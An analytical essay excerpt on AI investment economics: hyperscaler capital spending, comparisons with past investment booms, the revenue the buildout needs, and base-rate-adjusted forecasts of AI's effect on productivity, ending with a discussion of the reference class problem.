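*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' spending from their filings and from forecasts available in June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives newer plans from four of the companies, collected at the end of October.

| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, mid-year forecast | 2026, October plans |
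|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (mid-year figure) |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 |

The four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That brought their spending that year to over $515 billion by the end of September. Under their plans, they would spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

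These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. They include Amazon's warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that the totals increasingly understate AI investment because the companies also lease data centers. The totals also leave out smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave. Wachter and Wachter found five such builders, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

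The five large companies' spending equaled 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022 and 1.2 percent in 2025, and the mid-year forecast for 2026 was 2.4 percent. Telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the AI boom, because the companies spend part of the money abroad.

In Goldman Sachs's baseline model, annual AI investment grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion. The model starts from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue, so it reflects what investors already expect and is not independent evidence of demand.

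### Comparison with earlier booms

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, has estimated what the American part of the buildout will cost through 2032, and has revised the total in successive drafts. In March 2026 he put it at $8.2 trillion by multiplying 200 gigawatts of planned capacity by $41 billion per gigawatt. The September draft, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), raised it to $10.3 trillion, which included early spending on projects that companies would finish after 2032. The October version lowered it to nearly $9 trillion, although the capacity in operation by 2032 rose slightly, from 183 to 188 gigawatts. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), the newer scenario leaves out later proposals, which probably explains at least part of the drop. Brookings' *The $10 trillion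 question* (2026) still uses the September total.

The figures for earlier booms changed too. The March column below comes from Van Nieuwerburgh. The September figures for railroads and telecom come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The other September figures come from 许's *史上最大投资潮*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

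| American investment boom | Yearly share of GDP, March draft | Yearly share of GDP, September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Not included | About 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% | About 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | About 1.1% |
| Telecom and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |
| AI, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% (3.2% in October) |

The estimate for electrification halved in six months, so the historical shares are uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the shares for different booms were calculated on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. Still, AI's share is larger than that of every earlier boom in all three drafts.

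AI investment also looks larger because it is averaged over eight years, while railroad investment is averaged over twenty. At 2.24 percent of GDP a year for 20 years, railroad investment adds up to about 45 percent of one year's GDP. AI investment, at 3.2 percent a year for eight years, adds up to about 26 percent. By Ahamed's figures, American railroad investment reached nearly 5 percent of GDP in its peak years, the early 1870s.

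More importantly, the railroad figures measure actual spending, while most of the AI figure is still planned spending. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft assumes that companies never complete 227 of the 527 gigawatts they plan, or 43 percent. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, argues that even the reduced total shows only what would happen under certain assumptions, and considers half of it plausible. Half would be 1.6 percent of GDP a year, less than the railroads but more than telecom.

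### How much revenue the investment needs

To earn 10 percent a year before any borrowing, the capacity in Van Nieuwerburgh's October scenario would need revenue of $3.55 trillion a year. The calculation assumes that half of revenue remains after operating costs:

revenue needed = cash flow needed ÷ share of revenue left after operating costs = $1.775 trillion ÷ 0.5 = $3.55 trillion

The requirement would rise to $5.38 trillion if only a third of revenue remained, or to $5.7 trillion if computing equipment lasted three years instead of six. The $3.55 trillion is what the capacity would have to earn once fully in use, not a forecast of sales in 2032.

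American GDP is about $31.5 trillion. If it grows by 3 to 5 percent a year in current dollars, $3.55 trillion will be 8 or 9 percent of GDP in 2032. Some of that money will come from customers abroad, and some will replace what customers now spend on wages or older software.

The consultancy Bain and the bank JP Morgan have made other estimates, which cover different investments and periods. *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* (Eisenhammer, 2026) reports their newest ones. The website interest.co.nz gives Bain's earlier figure, and *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, on the investment blog anomalyinvestments, gives JP Morgan's.

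| Estimate | What it measures | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, earlier | New yearly revenue for a 10 percent return | $650 billion |
| Bain, earlier | New yearly AI revenue by 2030 | $2 trillion |
| Bain, September 2026 | New revenue within five years | More than $4.2 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | Yearly revenue from US capacity completed by 2032 | $3.55 trillion |
| JP Morgan, August 2026 | US productivity growth over ten years that would justify Nvidia's share price | 3 to 5 percent a year |

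Bain's $4.2 trillion is hard to compare with the other figures because it could be either a five-year total, which would average $840 billion a year, or a yearly amount that companies must reach by the end of the period. Bain concluded that productivity gains in existing markets would not be enough and that "entirely new markets must emerge," such as those for AI-guided robots or new battery materials.

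JP Morgan's productivity figure is the easiest to check against history. Growth of 3 percent a year would raise output per hour by 34 percent in a decade, and 5 percent would raise it by 63 percent. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75 percent a year, or 19 percent over the decade. Even 3 percent a year would require productivity to grow about as fast as it did from 1995 to 2004.

All of these are conditions for investors to earn a return. If competition drives down the price of AI, as it did with bandwidth and solar panels, revenue could fall far short of what investors need even if users benefit greatly.

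### AI revenue so far

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years. Eisenhammer reports that this is more than 100 times its 2025 revenue, so its revenue that year was below $5.2 billion, compared with OpenAI's $13 billion.

Anthropic has since grown very quickly. The blog vedanjanam, in *Financed Like Utilities*, puts its annualized revenue at $47 billion, and interest.co.nz mentions a rumored $60 billion. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, on the assumption that customers keep buying at the latest rate. Neither number comes from audited accounts, but $47 billion is at least nine times the company's full-year 2025 revenue.

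Growth at that rate rarely lasts, as telecom companies found when internet traffic slowed after 1996. But AI companies don't need to grow ninefold every year. The count of $50 billion to $150 billion in AI revenue comes from anomalyinvestments, which reached the upper figure by crediting AI with all recent growth in cloud computing. Getting from there to $3.55 trillion in six years would take growth of

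(3,550 ÷ 150)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 69 percent a year

from the upper figure, and about 100 percent a year from the lower one. Since Anthropic's annualized revenue alone is close to the lower figure, the upper one is probably a better starting point. Sales have clearly grown faster than that lately, though sustaining 69 percent becomes much harder once they reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Adding up the revenue of every company in the industry would count the same money several times, as Battelle's total for genomics did. Some of the revenue also comes from investors. If an AI developer raises $200 from investors and spends it all on computing, the cloud company and the chipmaker report revenue that no user of AI has paid for. The economist Torsten Slok thinks this is happening, and that the boom's profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).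 Chipmakers also invest in AI developers that buy their chips. Nvidia's sales are therefore much better evidence of how much companies are building than of what the public will pay for AI.

### Inferring a productivity jump from spending

Wachter and Wachter instead assume that the large technology companies are not wasting their shareholders' money, and calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending.

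In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to how productive that capital is. To estimate how much more capital the five companies now want, Wachter and Wachter start with 2022, when the companies spent $155 billion. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year and that the 2022 spending only replaced this loss, so the companies' capital was then worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion.

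From 2024 to 2027, by their count, the companies will spend $2,452 billion. Some of this raises the capital to its new level and some replaces equipment that wears out. If J is the new level divided by the old, total spending comes to

620 × [0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J]

The 0.25 replaces the first year's losses on the old capital. The next term is the expansion, which the model places entirely in the first year, and the last one replaces three years of losses on the larger amount. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives

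J = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies are behaving as if the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of American output before the boom, had become 2.7 times as productive. That gain would add about 5 percentage points to growth in the whole economy by 2030.

When Wachter and Wachter published this calculation in June, much of the spending had not happened. Their $1,090 billion estimate for 2027 makes up 44 percent of the total, and no company had issued formal plans for that year. If 2027 spending only matches the $755 billion forecast for 2026, J falls to about 2.4. The result is more sensitive to the starting amount of AI capital. Part of the $155 billion spent in 2022 paid for warehouses and other non-AI assets, so the starting amount was probably less than $620 billion and the implied jump larger.

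The assumption that the companies know what they are doing is a more serious problem than either of these. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method can show what managers believe about productivity, but not whether those beliefs are right. They mention the fiber-optic boom as a warning. An economist applying the same method to telecom companies in 2000 would have inferred an enormous rise in the value of bandwidth.

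Competition can also lead companies to spend more than even accurate beliefs would justify. If five companies each invest enough to win most of the market, at least four will be disappointed. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and the implied jump ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These jumps are still large, but at most one of the five companies can be the only survivor.

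The model also includes a possible further jump of the same size in each of two successive years. Wachter and Wachter give each jump a 50 percent chance because that probability expresses the greatest uncertainty. The extra growth by 2030 is 5 percentage points with no further jump and 58 with two. The spending data determine the size of each jump, but the probabilities are an assumption.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity

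Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Forecast | Measure | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity | Ten years | Adds up savings on tasks | At most about 0.7% in total |
| Arnon, 2025 | Productivity and GDP | By 2035 | Model from the Wharton School | 1.5% in total |
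| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labor productivity growth | Ten years after wide adoption | Share of work that AI could automate | About 1.5 points a year |
| Congressional Budget Office | All productivity growth, from AI or anything else | Ten years | Official baseline | 1.75% a year |
| Anthropic | Economic growth | The year 2030 | Three scenarios, without probabilities | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
| Wachter and Wachter, 2026 | Extra GDP growth | By 2030 | Inferred from investment | 5 to 58 points in total |

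Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize, starts with a simple rule. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, then

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be worth the cost within ten years for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Two early experiments had found average labor savings of 27 percent, which reduces the total cost of a task by about 15.4 percent because labor is only part of the cost. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. Because the experiments involved relatively easy tasks, Acemoglu lowered the estimate to less than 0.55 percent.

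The rule is a sound approximation, but its inputs describe the AI of 2023. Newer systems can do work that those could not, and the result is sensitive to the inputs. If AI helped with half of all tasks, companies found it worthwhile for half of those, and the saving was 30 percent, the gain would be 7.5 percent, more than ten times the original estimate. The rule also leaves out new products and discoveries, which supporters of AI expect to matter most.

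Goldman Sachs published one of the larger estimates in 2023. Its economists estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of American work, and that many displaced workers would find other productive jobs. They concluded that labor productivity could grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for a decade, a cumulative gain of roughly 16 percent. But the decade begins only once adoption is widespread, and the forecast gives no date for that, so slow growth can't refute it.

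Anthropic's scenarios describe a single year, 2030. In them, the economy would grow 2 percent without AI, so AI adds 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 percentage points. Anthropic attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so growth anywhere between the lowest and the highest would not prove them wrong. The Congressional Budget Office's 1.75 percent figure is much easier to check, although checking it won't show how much of the growth came from AI.

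### Productivity statistics and company surveys

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.2 percent in 2025, according to official figures cited in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). The average over the previous decade was 1.4 percent. In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7 percent for 2025 and suggested that the benefits of AI were beginning to appear. The official figure, published a few weeks later, was lower but still consistent with that idea.

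One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Brynjolfsson based his case partly on a revision that cut the count of American jobs by 403,000 while output stayed strong. The cut was about 0.25 percent of jobs, so it alone added about a quarter of a point to measured productivity growth. Productivity also grew quickly in some earlier years for reasons unrelated to AI.

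If AI were responsible for productivity growth, industries that use it heavily should be pulling ahead. Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, divided industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per hour grew faster in information, finance and professional services than in construction or hotels, but the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly steady. In August 2026 JP Morgan wrote that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive."

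AI already shows up in GDP, but mainly as spending. Wells reports that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite a share of about a fifth for the year to the fourth quarter. The periods differ, and the treatment of imports very likely does too. When a company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Soto and colleagues found that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. Both estimates are of spending on building data centers, not the value of what the data centers produce.

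Companies report little change so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Wells, just under 70 percent of the companies used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity and over 90 percent none on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is about half a percentage point a year, several times Acemoglu's figure and a third of Goldman Sachs's.

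A separate survey of American finance chiefs at the end of 2025 gave similar results. Most saw little or no improvement in the past year, and 65 to 70 percent expected at most a modest improvement in the next. Both surveys came before the rapid rise in Anthropic's revenue, so they may miss recent changes. Executives may also fail to notice an improvement of 1 or 2 percent, or may not know how much of it came from AI.

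### Experiments with AI tools

Controlled studies have found much larger effects on individual tasks. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave writing and other office tasks to 453 college-educated people and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and their work was 18 percent better. In another study, which followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, agents resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour. Among nearly 5,000 software developers at three companies, those with access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks.

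All three studies tested tools from 2023 or earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with newer tools in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

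The sample was small, and people who know a project well have less to gain from help. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, the results suggested that AI made developers faster. But METR considered these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so those who expected the largest gains were probably missing from the comparison. This problem will affect any future trial that asks people to give up a tool they depend on.

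Trials also go out of date quickly. Soto and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months, which is less time than most trials take to run and publish. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The finding that people judge their own speed badly probably still holds, which is a reason to be cautious about both enthusiastic users and unimpressed executives.

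### Why task-level gains may not reach national statistics

Even a large and genuine gain on one task can be small by the time it reaches the whole economy. Suppose AI reduces the time a programmer needs for writing code by 40 percent, and writing code takes up a quarter of the week. The programmer saves 10 percent of the week. If programmers and others with similar savings account for a tenth of all hours worked, the national saving is

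0.40 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1 percent

Spread over five years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, less than the effect of the job revision in 2025.

The company may not gain even the 10 percent. If new code has to wait for another team to test it, writing it faster only makes the queue longer. Soto and colleagues cite such bottlenecks and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems as one reason faster work on a task may not raise a company's output. They add that many companies reporting AI use it very little, and that results from programmers may not carry over to industries such as construction.

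Some gains from AI may not appear in the figures. Statisticians often infer the output of a service from what customers pay for it. If a law firm uses AI to draft 100 contracts for $700 each instead of $1,000, its revenue falls from $100,000 to $70,000. Unless the price index captures the discount, the firm appears to have produced 30 percent less, even though it did the same amount of work. An article published by the IMF (2026) argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count spending on data centers, and understate its wider effects. But mismeasurement would have to be very large to hide a boom, and it explained little of the slowdown after 2005.

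Timing may be another reason. Liberty Street Economics (2026) suggests that AI may follow the productivity J-curve. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, told Reuters that earlier revolutionary technologies usually took about 10 to 50 years to affect productivity. If AI takes even 15 years, most of the gains could arrive after the data centers completed by 2032 must start earning $3.55 trillion a year.

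## What the base rates imply for AI productivity forecasts

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth, which would make output per hour about 16 percent higher after a decade. If AI delivers the same share of its promised gain as five earlier technology programs did on average, the increase will be about 6 percent. This correction is rough because the five programs' results ranged from everything promised to nothing. It adjusts for promoters' optimism, so it shouldn't be applied to cautious estimates such as Acemoglu's.

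### Discounting 1.5 points a year

If the realized-to-promised ratio applies to each year's extra growth, then

gain = (1 + ratio × 0.015)^(years of extra growth) − 1

If the forecast gain is 1.5 percent a year, the total gain over ten years is 16.1 percent at a realized-to-forecast ratio of 1, 11.0 percent at a ratio of 0.7, and 4.6 percent at a ratio of 0.3. If the full gains start five years late, only five years of them fall within the decade, and the total is 7.7 percent (1.015⁵ − 1).

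After ten years, a five-year delay produces almost the same gain as a ratio of 0.5, which gives 7.8 percent. Five years later, the delayed gain has reached the full 16 percent, while the gain at a ratio of 0.5 is still 7.8 percent. A lender who needs repayment within the decade is equally badly off in both cases, but the public eventually gains more if the benefits are only delayed.

The ratio has to measure extra growth rather than total growth. Extending Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's projection to 2019 gives a ratio of about 0.7 for total growth after 2004. But over that period, productivity grew no faster than it had before the internet boom, so the ratio for extra growth was 0.

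### Ratios that the cases support

A productivity forecast concerns only benefits, so some of the earlier ratios don't belong in this calculation. Watson Health's 0.28 and the Railway Mania's 0.64 measure what investors got for their money, and the benefit-cost ratios for public works include construction overruns. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, actual benefits averaged 0.94 of the forecast across all projects, but two-thirds of those projects were roads. Giving each of the eight project types equal weight lowers the average to 0.83.

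Five technology cases have a usable ratio of what was delivered to what was promised. The genome project delivered its sequence (1), Lux's nanotechnology market reached about half its forecast for 2014 (0.5), and American online retail reached 0.41 of its forecast. Waymo provides about a tenth of the trips it planned, four years after the due date (0.1), and the American fusion plant due around 2000 doesn't exist (0). The average ratio is 0.4.

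| Reference class | Ratio or delay | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Public works, benefits, average of eight types | 0.83 | 13.2% |
| Rail projects, benefits | 0.66 | 10.4% |
| Five technology programs | 0.4 | 6.2% |
| Earlier AI, robotaxi trips | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| General-purpose technologies, short delay | Full gains after five years | 7.7% |
| General-purpose technologies, long delay | No gains for ten years or more | 0% |

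None of these ratios comes from a forecast of productivity. Using them assumes that forecasts of output per hour are off by about as much as forecasts of passengers or sales, which nobody has tested. Government research programs would make a poor reference class on their own, because the ratio is 1 for the genome sequence and 0 for fusion.

General-purpose technologies have sometimes produced gains as large as Goldman Sachs expects from AI, but the gains can take decades to arrive. According to *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), the electric motor and the personal computer were each followed by an increase of roughly 1.5 points. Steam power was slower. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that it contributed little to British growth before 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Another economic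 historian, Nick von Tunzelmann, estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. According to an IMF article, the industries using steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy.

The lag before a new technology raises productivity may be getting shorter. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) found substantial lags for steam and electricity but a smaller one for information technology. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) concluded that information technology was already contributing a relatively large amount before 1995. On that view, the real puzzle is why economists had expected more from computers sooner. But three technologies, all of them successes, are too few to establish a trend.

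### How wide the range is

Five cases also say little about the average ratio for technology programs in general. Their standard deviation is 0.39, so a 95 percent range for that average is

0.40 ± 2.78 × 0.39 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.40 ± 0.49

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample has only five programs. The range runs from below zero to 0.89, which corresponds to a gain of 0 to 14 percent. Even this range assumes that the programs were sampled at random, but all five are famous.

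Adding a single success can reverse the result. Solar capacity has already reached 4.8 times the IEA's 2012 projection for 2035. Including it raises the average ratio to 1.14 and the "discounted" gain from AI to about 18 percent, more than the original forecast. Large samples also contain projects that far exceed their forecasts. Rail projects have an average benefit ratio of 0.66, but one German light-rail line in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, from Karlsruhe to Bretten, produced 2.58 times its forecast benefits.

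### Adding direct evidence about AI

A forecast from the record alone ignores everything people have learned about AI itself. One attempt to use that evidence is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which measured how much language models help with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and projected how much more future models will help. It multiplies three numbers:

19.9% of tasks × 175.1% higher productivity × 57% labor share of costs ≈ 20% over ten years

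Acemoglu used the same kind of rule with much smaller inputs, but his version multiplies by the cost saving on each task, which can't exceed 100 percent. If 175.1 percent means that workers do 2.75 times as much per hour, the labor cost of a task falls by 1 − 1 ÷ 2.75, or 64 percent. Using 64 percent lowers the gain from 20 percent to about 7 percent, or somewhat more than 7 if people do more of the tasks that now cost less. Over ten years, a 7 percent gain is 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with 1.8 for a 20 percent gain.

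The correction formula of Kahneman and Tversky can combine such an estimate with the outside view. Rearranged as a weighted average, it becomes

combined forecast = r × direct estimate + (1 − r) × outside view

where r is the weight on direct evidence. With a ratio of 0.4, the outside view is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points a year.

| Weight on direct evidence (r) | Ten-year gain if the direct estimate is 0.7 points | Ten-year gain if the direct estimate is 1.8 points |
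|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.4 | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.8 | 7.0% | 16.7% |

The weight hardly matters when the direct estimate is close to the outside view. When they are far apart, it is worth checking the arithmetic behind the direct estimate before arguing about the weight.

Ideally r would come from a record of similar forecasts and their outcomes, but no such record exists for AI's effect on productivity. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking instead how often the forecaster could tell which of two cases will turn out higher. If the answer is a share p of the time, r is roughly 2p − 1. In their example, a publisher who can correctly rank 80 percent of pairs of manuscripts by future sales has an r of 0.6. If books in the category sell 4,000 copies on average and the publisher expects 12,000 for a new one, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. An economist who could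 tell 70 percent of the time which of two technologies would do more for productivity over a decade would have an r of 0.4. The 70 percent is a guess and probably too high, because experts tend to remember the times they were right.

Direct evidence deserves more weight when it covers many companies, uses current tools and measures a company's whole output instead of single tasks. By that standard, several years of faster growth in the industries that use AI most would be strong evidence, while METR's 2025 trial with 16 developers should count for little. Forecasters who regularly see their predictions scored also deserve more weight. Kahneman and Tversky note that weather forecasters gave accurate ranges for the next day's temperature, while most people's ranges are far too narrow. The true value typically falls outside the ranges people are 98 percent sure of more than 25 percent of the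 time.

The outside view deserves more weight when the reference class is large, its outcomes are close together, and researchers chose the cases without knowing how they ended. The five technology programs meet none of these conditions. Agreement among a few studies is also a weaker reason for confidence than it seems. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' class standing from their grades. People made nearly the same prediction for a student with a single B as for one with an A and a C, but they were much more confident about the student with the single B, even though they had one grade to go on instead of two.

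Moderately good evidence shifts a forecast but narrows its range only slightly. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for its class, where r is the correlation between the evidence and the outcome. When r is 0.4, the range is 92 percent as wide.

Many economists already seem to combine the two views informally. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts. Most economists expected significant progress in AI but forecast growth close to past rates, citing historical base rates and slow adoption. An extra half point a year for a decade would make GDP about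 5 percent larger, close to the discounted Goldman Sachs forecast. The economists drew on much the same history, so their answers don't independently confirm that forecast.

### When a discount is justified

Promoters' forecasts need a discount because promoters gain when others believe them, and because projects with overestimated returns are more likely to be chosen (the winner's curse). Neither reason applies to Acemoglu, who had no project to finance and whose estimate is among the lowest. Multiplying his 0.7 percent by 0.4 would give 0.3 percent, but no evidence supports that adjustment. A skeptic who picks the lowest of many estimates may make the opposite selection error and end up with one that is too low.

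The IEA's solar projections show that sober forecasters can underestimate a technology's growth by a large factor. But one agency's record is not a base rate for academic economists, and nobody seems to have collected their forecasts about new technologies. The sensible course is to keep Acemoglu's estimate, allow a wide margin of error around it, and debate its inputs.

Goldman Sachs is an intermediate case. It had no single project to sell, although investment banks earn fees when companies raise money. Its forecast also became famous partly because it was high. McKinsey expected generative AI to add 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, and the OECD estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI. Discounting Goldman Sachs's forecast from 1.5 points to 0.6 puts it within both ranges. The same discount would reduce McKinsey's lower forecast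 to between 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is harder to justify.

The discount fits Wachter and Wachter's estimate much better, because that estimate depends on what the companies building data centers believe. In slides on the same work, Wachter and Wachter say these companies may be betting on the wrong technical approach, and treat the implied gain as an upper bound on the true gain. A ratio of 0.4 would cut the extra growth by 2030 in their lowest scenario from about 5 percentage points to about 2.

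Losses for investors are not a reason to lower a productivity forecast. American railroads earned about 3.4 percent a year on their capital, while the social return was several times higher. Their network peaked at 254,000 miles in 1916, and about 63 percent of that mileage was gone by 2020. Wachter and Wachter point out that the decline came decades after the boom and that output per person had nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Railroads caused only part of that growth, but they show that companies can overbuild a productive technology. A crash can still shrink the gain in a given decade by interrupting construction. By Ahamed's estimate, the Panic of 1873 set the American network back by about half a decade. The table shows 7.7 percent for a delay of that length.

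### The reference class problem

The expected gain in the table ranges from nothing to 13 percent, depending on whether we group AI with railways, robotaxis or steam engines, and in a sense it belongs with all of them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event falls into many classes with different rates, and we can't tell from the rates alone which class to use. For example, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner, and there may be too few 60-year-olds who do both to estimate a life expectancy for that group.

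Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the choice of class with a sales forecast for a new novel. Other books by the same author are the closest match, but the new one may sell better or worse than any of them. All hardcover novels are a large but very mixed class, so books on the same topic may be the best compromise. For AI, the narrowest useful class would be the measured productivity effects of earlier AI systems. Nobody has measured those effects for the whole economy, so Reichenbach's rule means using the broader classes in the table.

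Another reply is to let data choose the reference class. In 2009 the law professor Edward Cheng proposed choosing it the way statisticians choose between models, by rewarding a good fit and penalizing complexity. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that statistics can't solve it for an individual case. A bank with 100,000 loans can test whether a borrower's job or town better predicts default. There is only one AI boom, but forecasters could get many cases from it by predicting productivity for hundreds of industries and scoring the predictions each year.

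Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that relying on expert judgment doesn't avoid the problem, because every theory of probability that offers real guidance faces some version of it. Hájek's solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. AI would then have, for example, one chance of raising productivity by 10 percent given that it resembles electricity and another given that it resembles robotaxis, but no single overall chance. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to act on.

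The choice matters most when one class has far larger outcomes than the others. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is emerging as a general-purpose technology, whose effects usually unfold gradually, but that it could also become a rarer, "revolutionary" one. Suppose an ordinary technology adds 6.2 percent in a decade, a revolutionary one adds 10 points a year, or 159 percent, and the chance of the second is one in ten. The average gain is

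0.9 × 6.2% + 0.1 × 159% ≈ 21%

which describes neither outcome. It is more informative to give the two results separately, along with the chance of each.

The choice of reference class sometimes makes little difference to a decision. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia's share price in August 2026 was justified only if American productivity grew at least 3 percent a year for a decade. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75 percent, so AI would have to add at least 1.25 points, or 0.83 of the gain Goldman Sachs forecasts. Among the classes in the table, only the average for public works reaches that ratio, and it barely does. If the Congressional Budget Office's projection already includes some gains from AI, the required ratio is higher.

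### Which forecasts the record undermines

The record gives the most reason to doubt forecasts that promise large gains soon and come from people who profit when others believe them. It also gives reason to doubt PwC's forecast that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the global economy in 2030. Even PwC's least favorable scenario is 71 percent of its main estimate, while four of the five technology programs returned less than 71 percent of what they promised.

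The record doesn't rule out forecasts of a large productivity gain at some unspecified time, but only because no result can contradict them. It is also no reason to discount forecasts of what AI will be able to do, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's capabilities.

A base rate can't correct forecasts of explosive growth either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between the highest and lowest growth forecasts largely to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most kinds of human work), which AI researchers expect and most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, economists forecast GDP growth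 of only 3.5 percent a year.

Growth far above that has happened before, but not in countries that were already rich. In Wachter and Wachter's table of growth episodes, output per person rose 8 to 13 times in 25 to 30 years in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China, or roughly 8 to 10 percent a year. Those countries could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. In Anthropic's highest scenario, the economy grows 15.4 percent in 2030, faster than any of those countries averaged.

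Kahneman and Tversky anticipated the objection that their method will almost never predict an outcome outside the range of past outcomes. They replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many others as exceptional. That is a good reason to keep explosive growth out of the central forecast, but it doesn't show that its probability is too small to plan for.

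## Where AI differs from the earlier technologies

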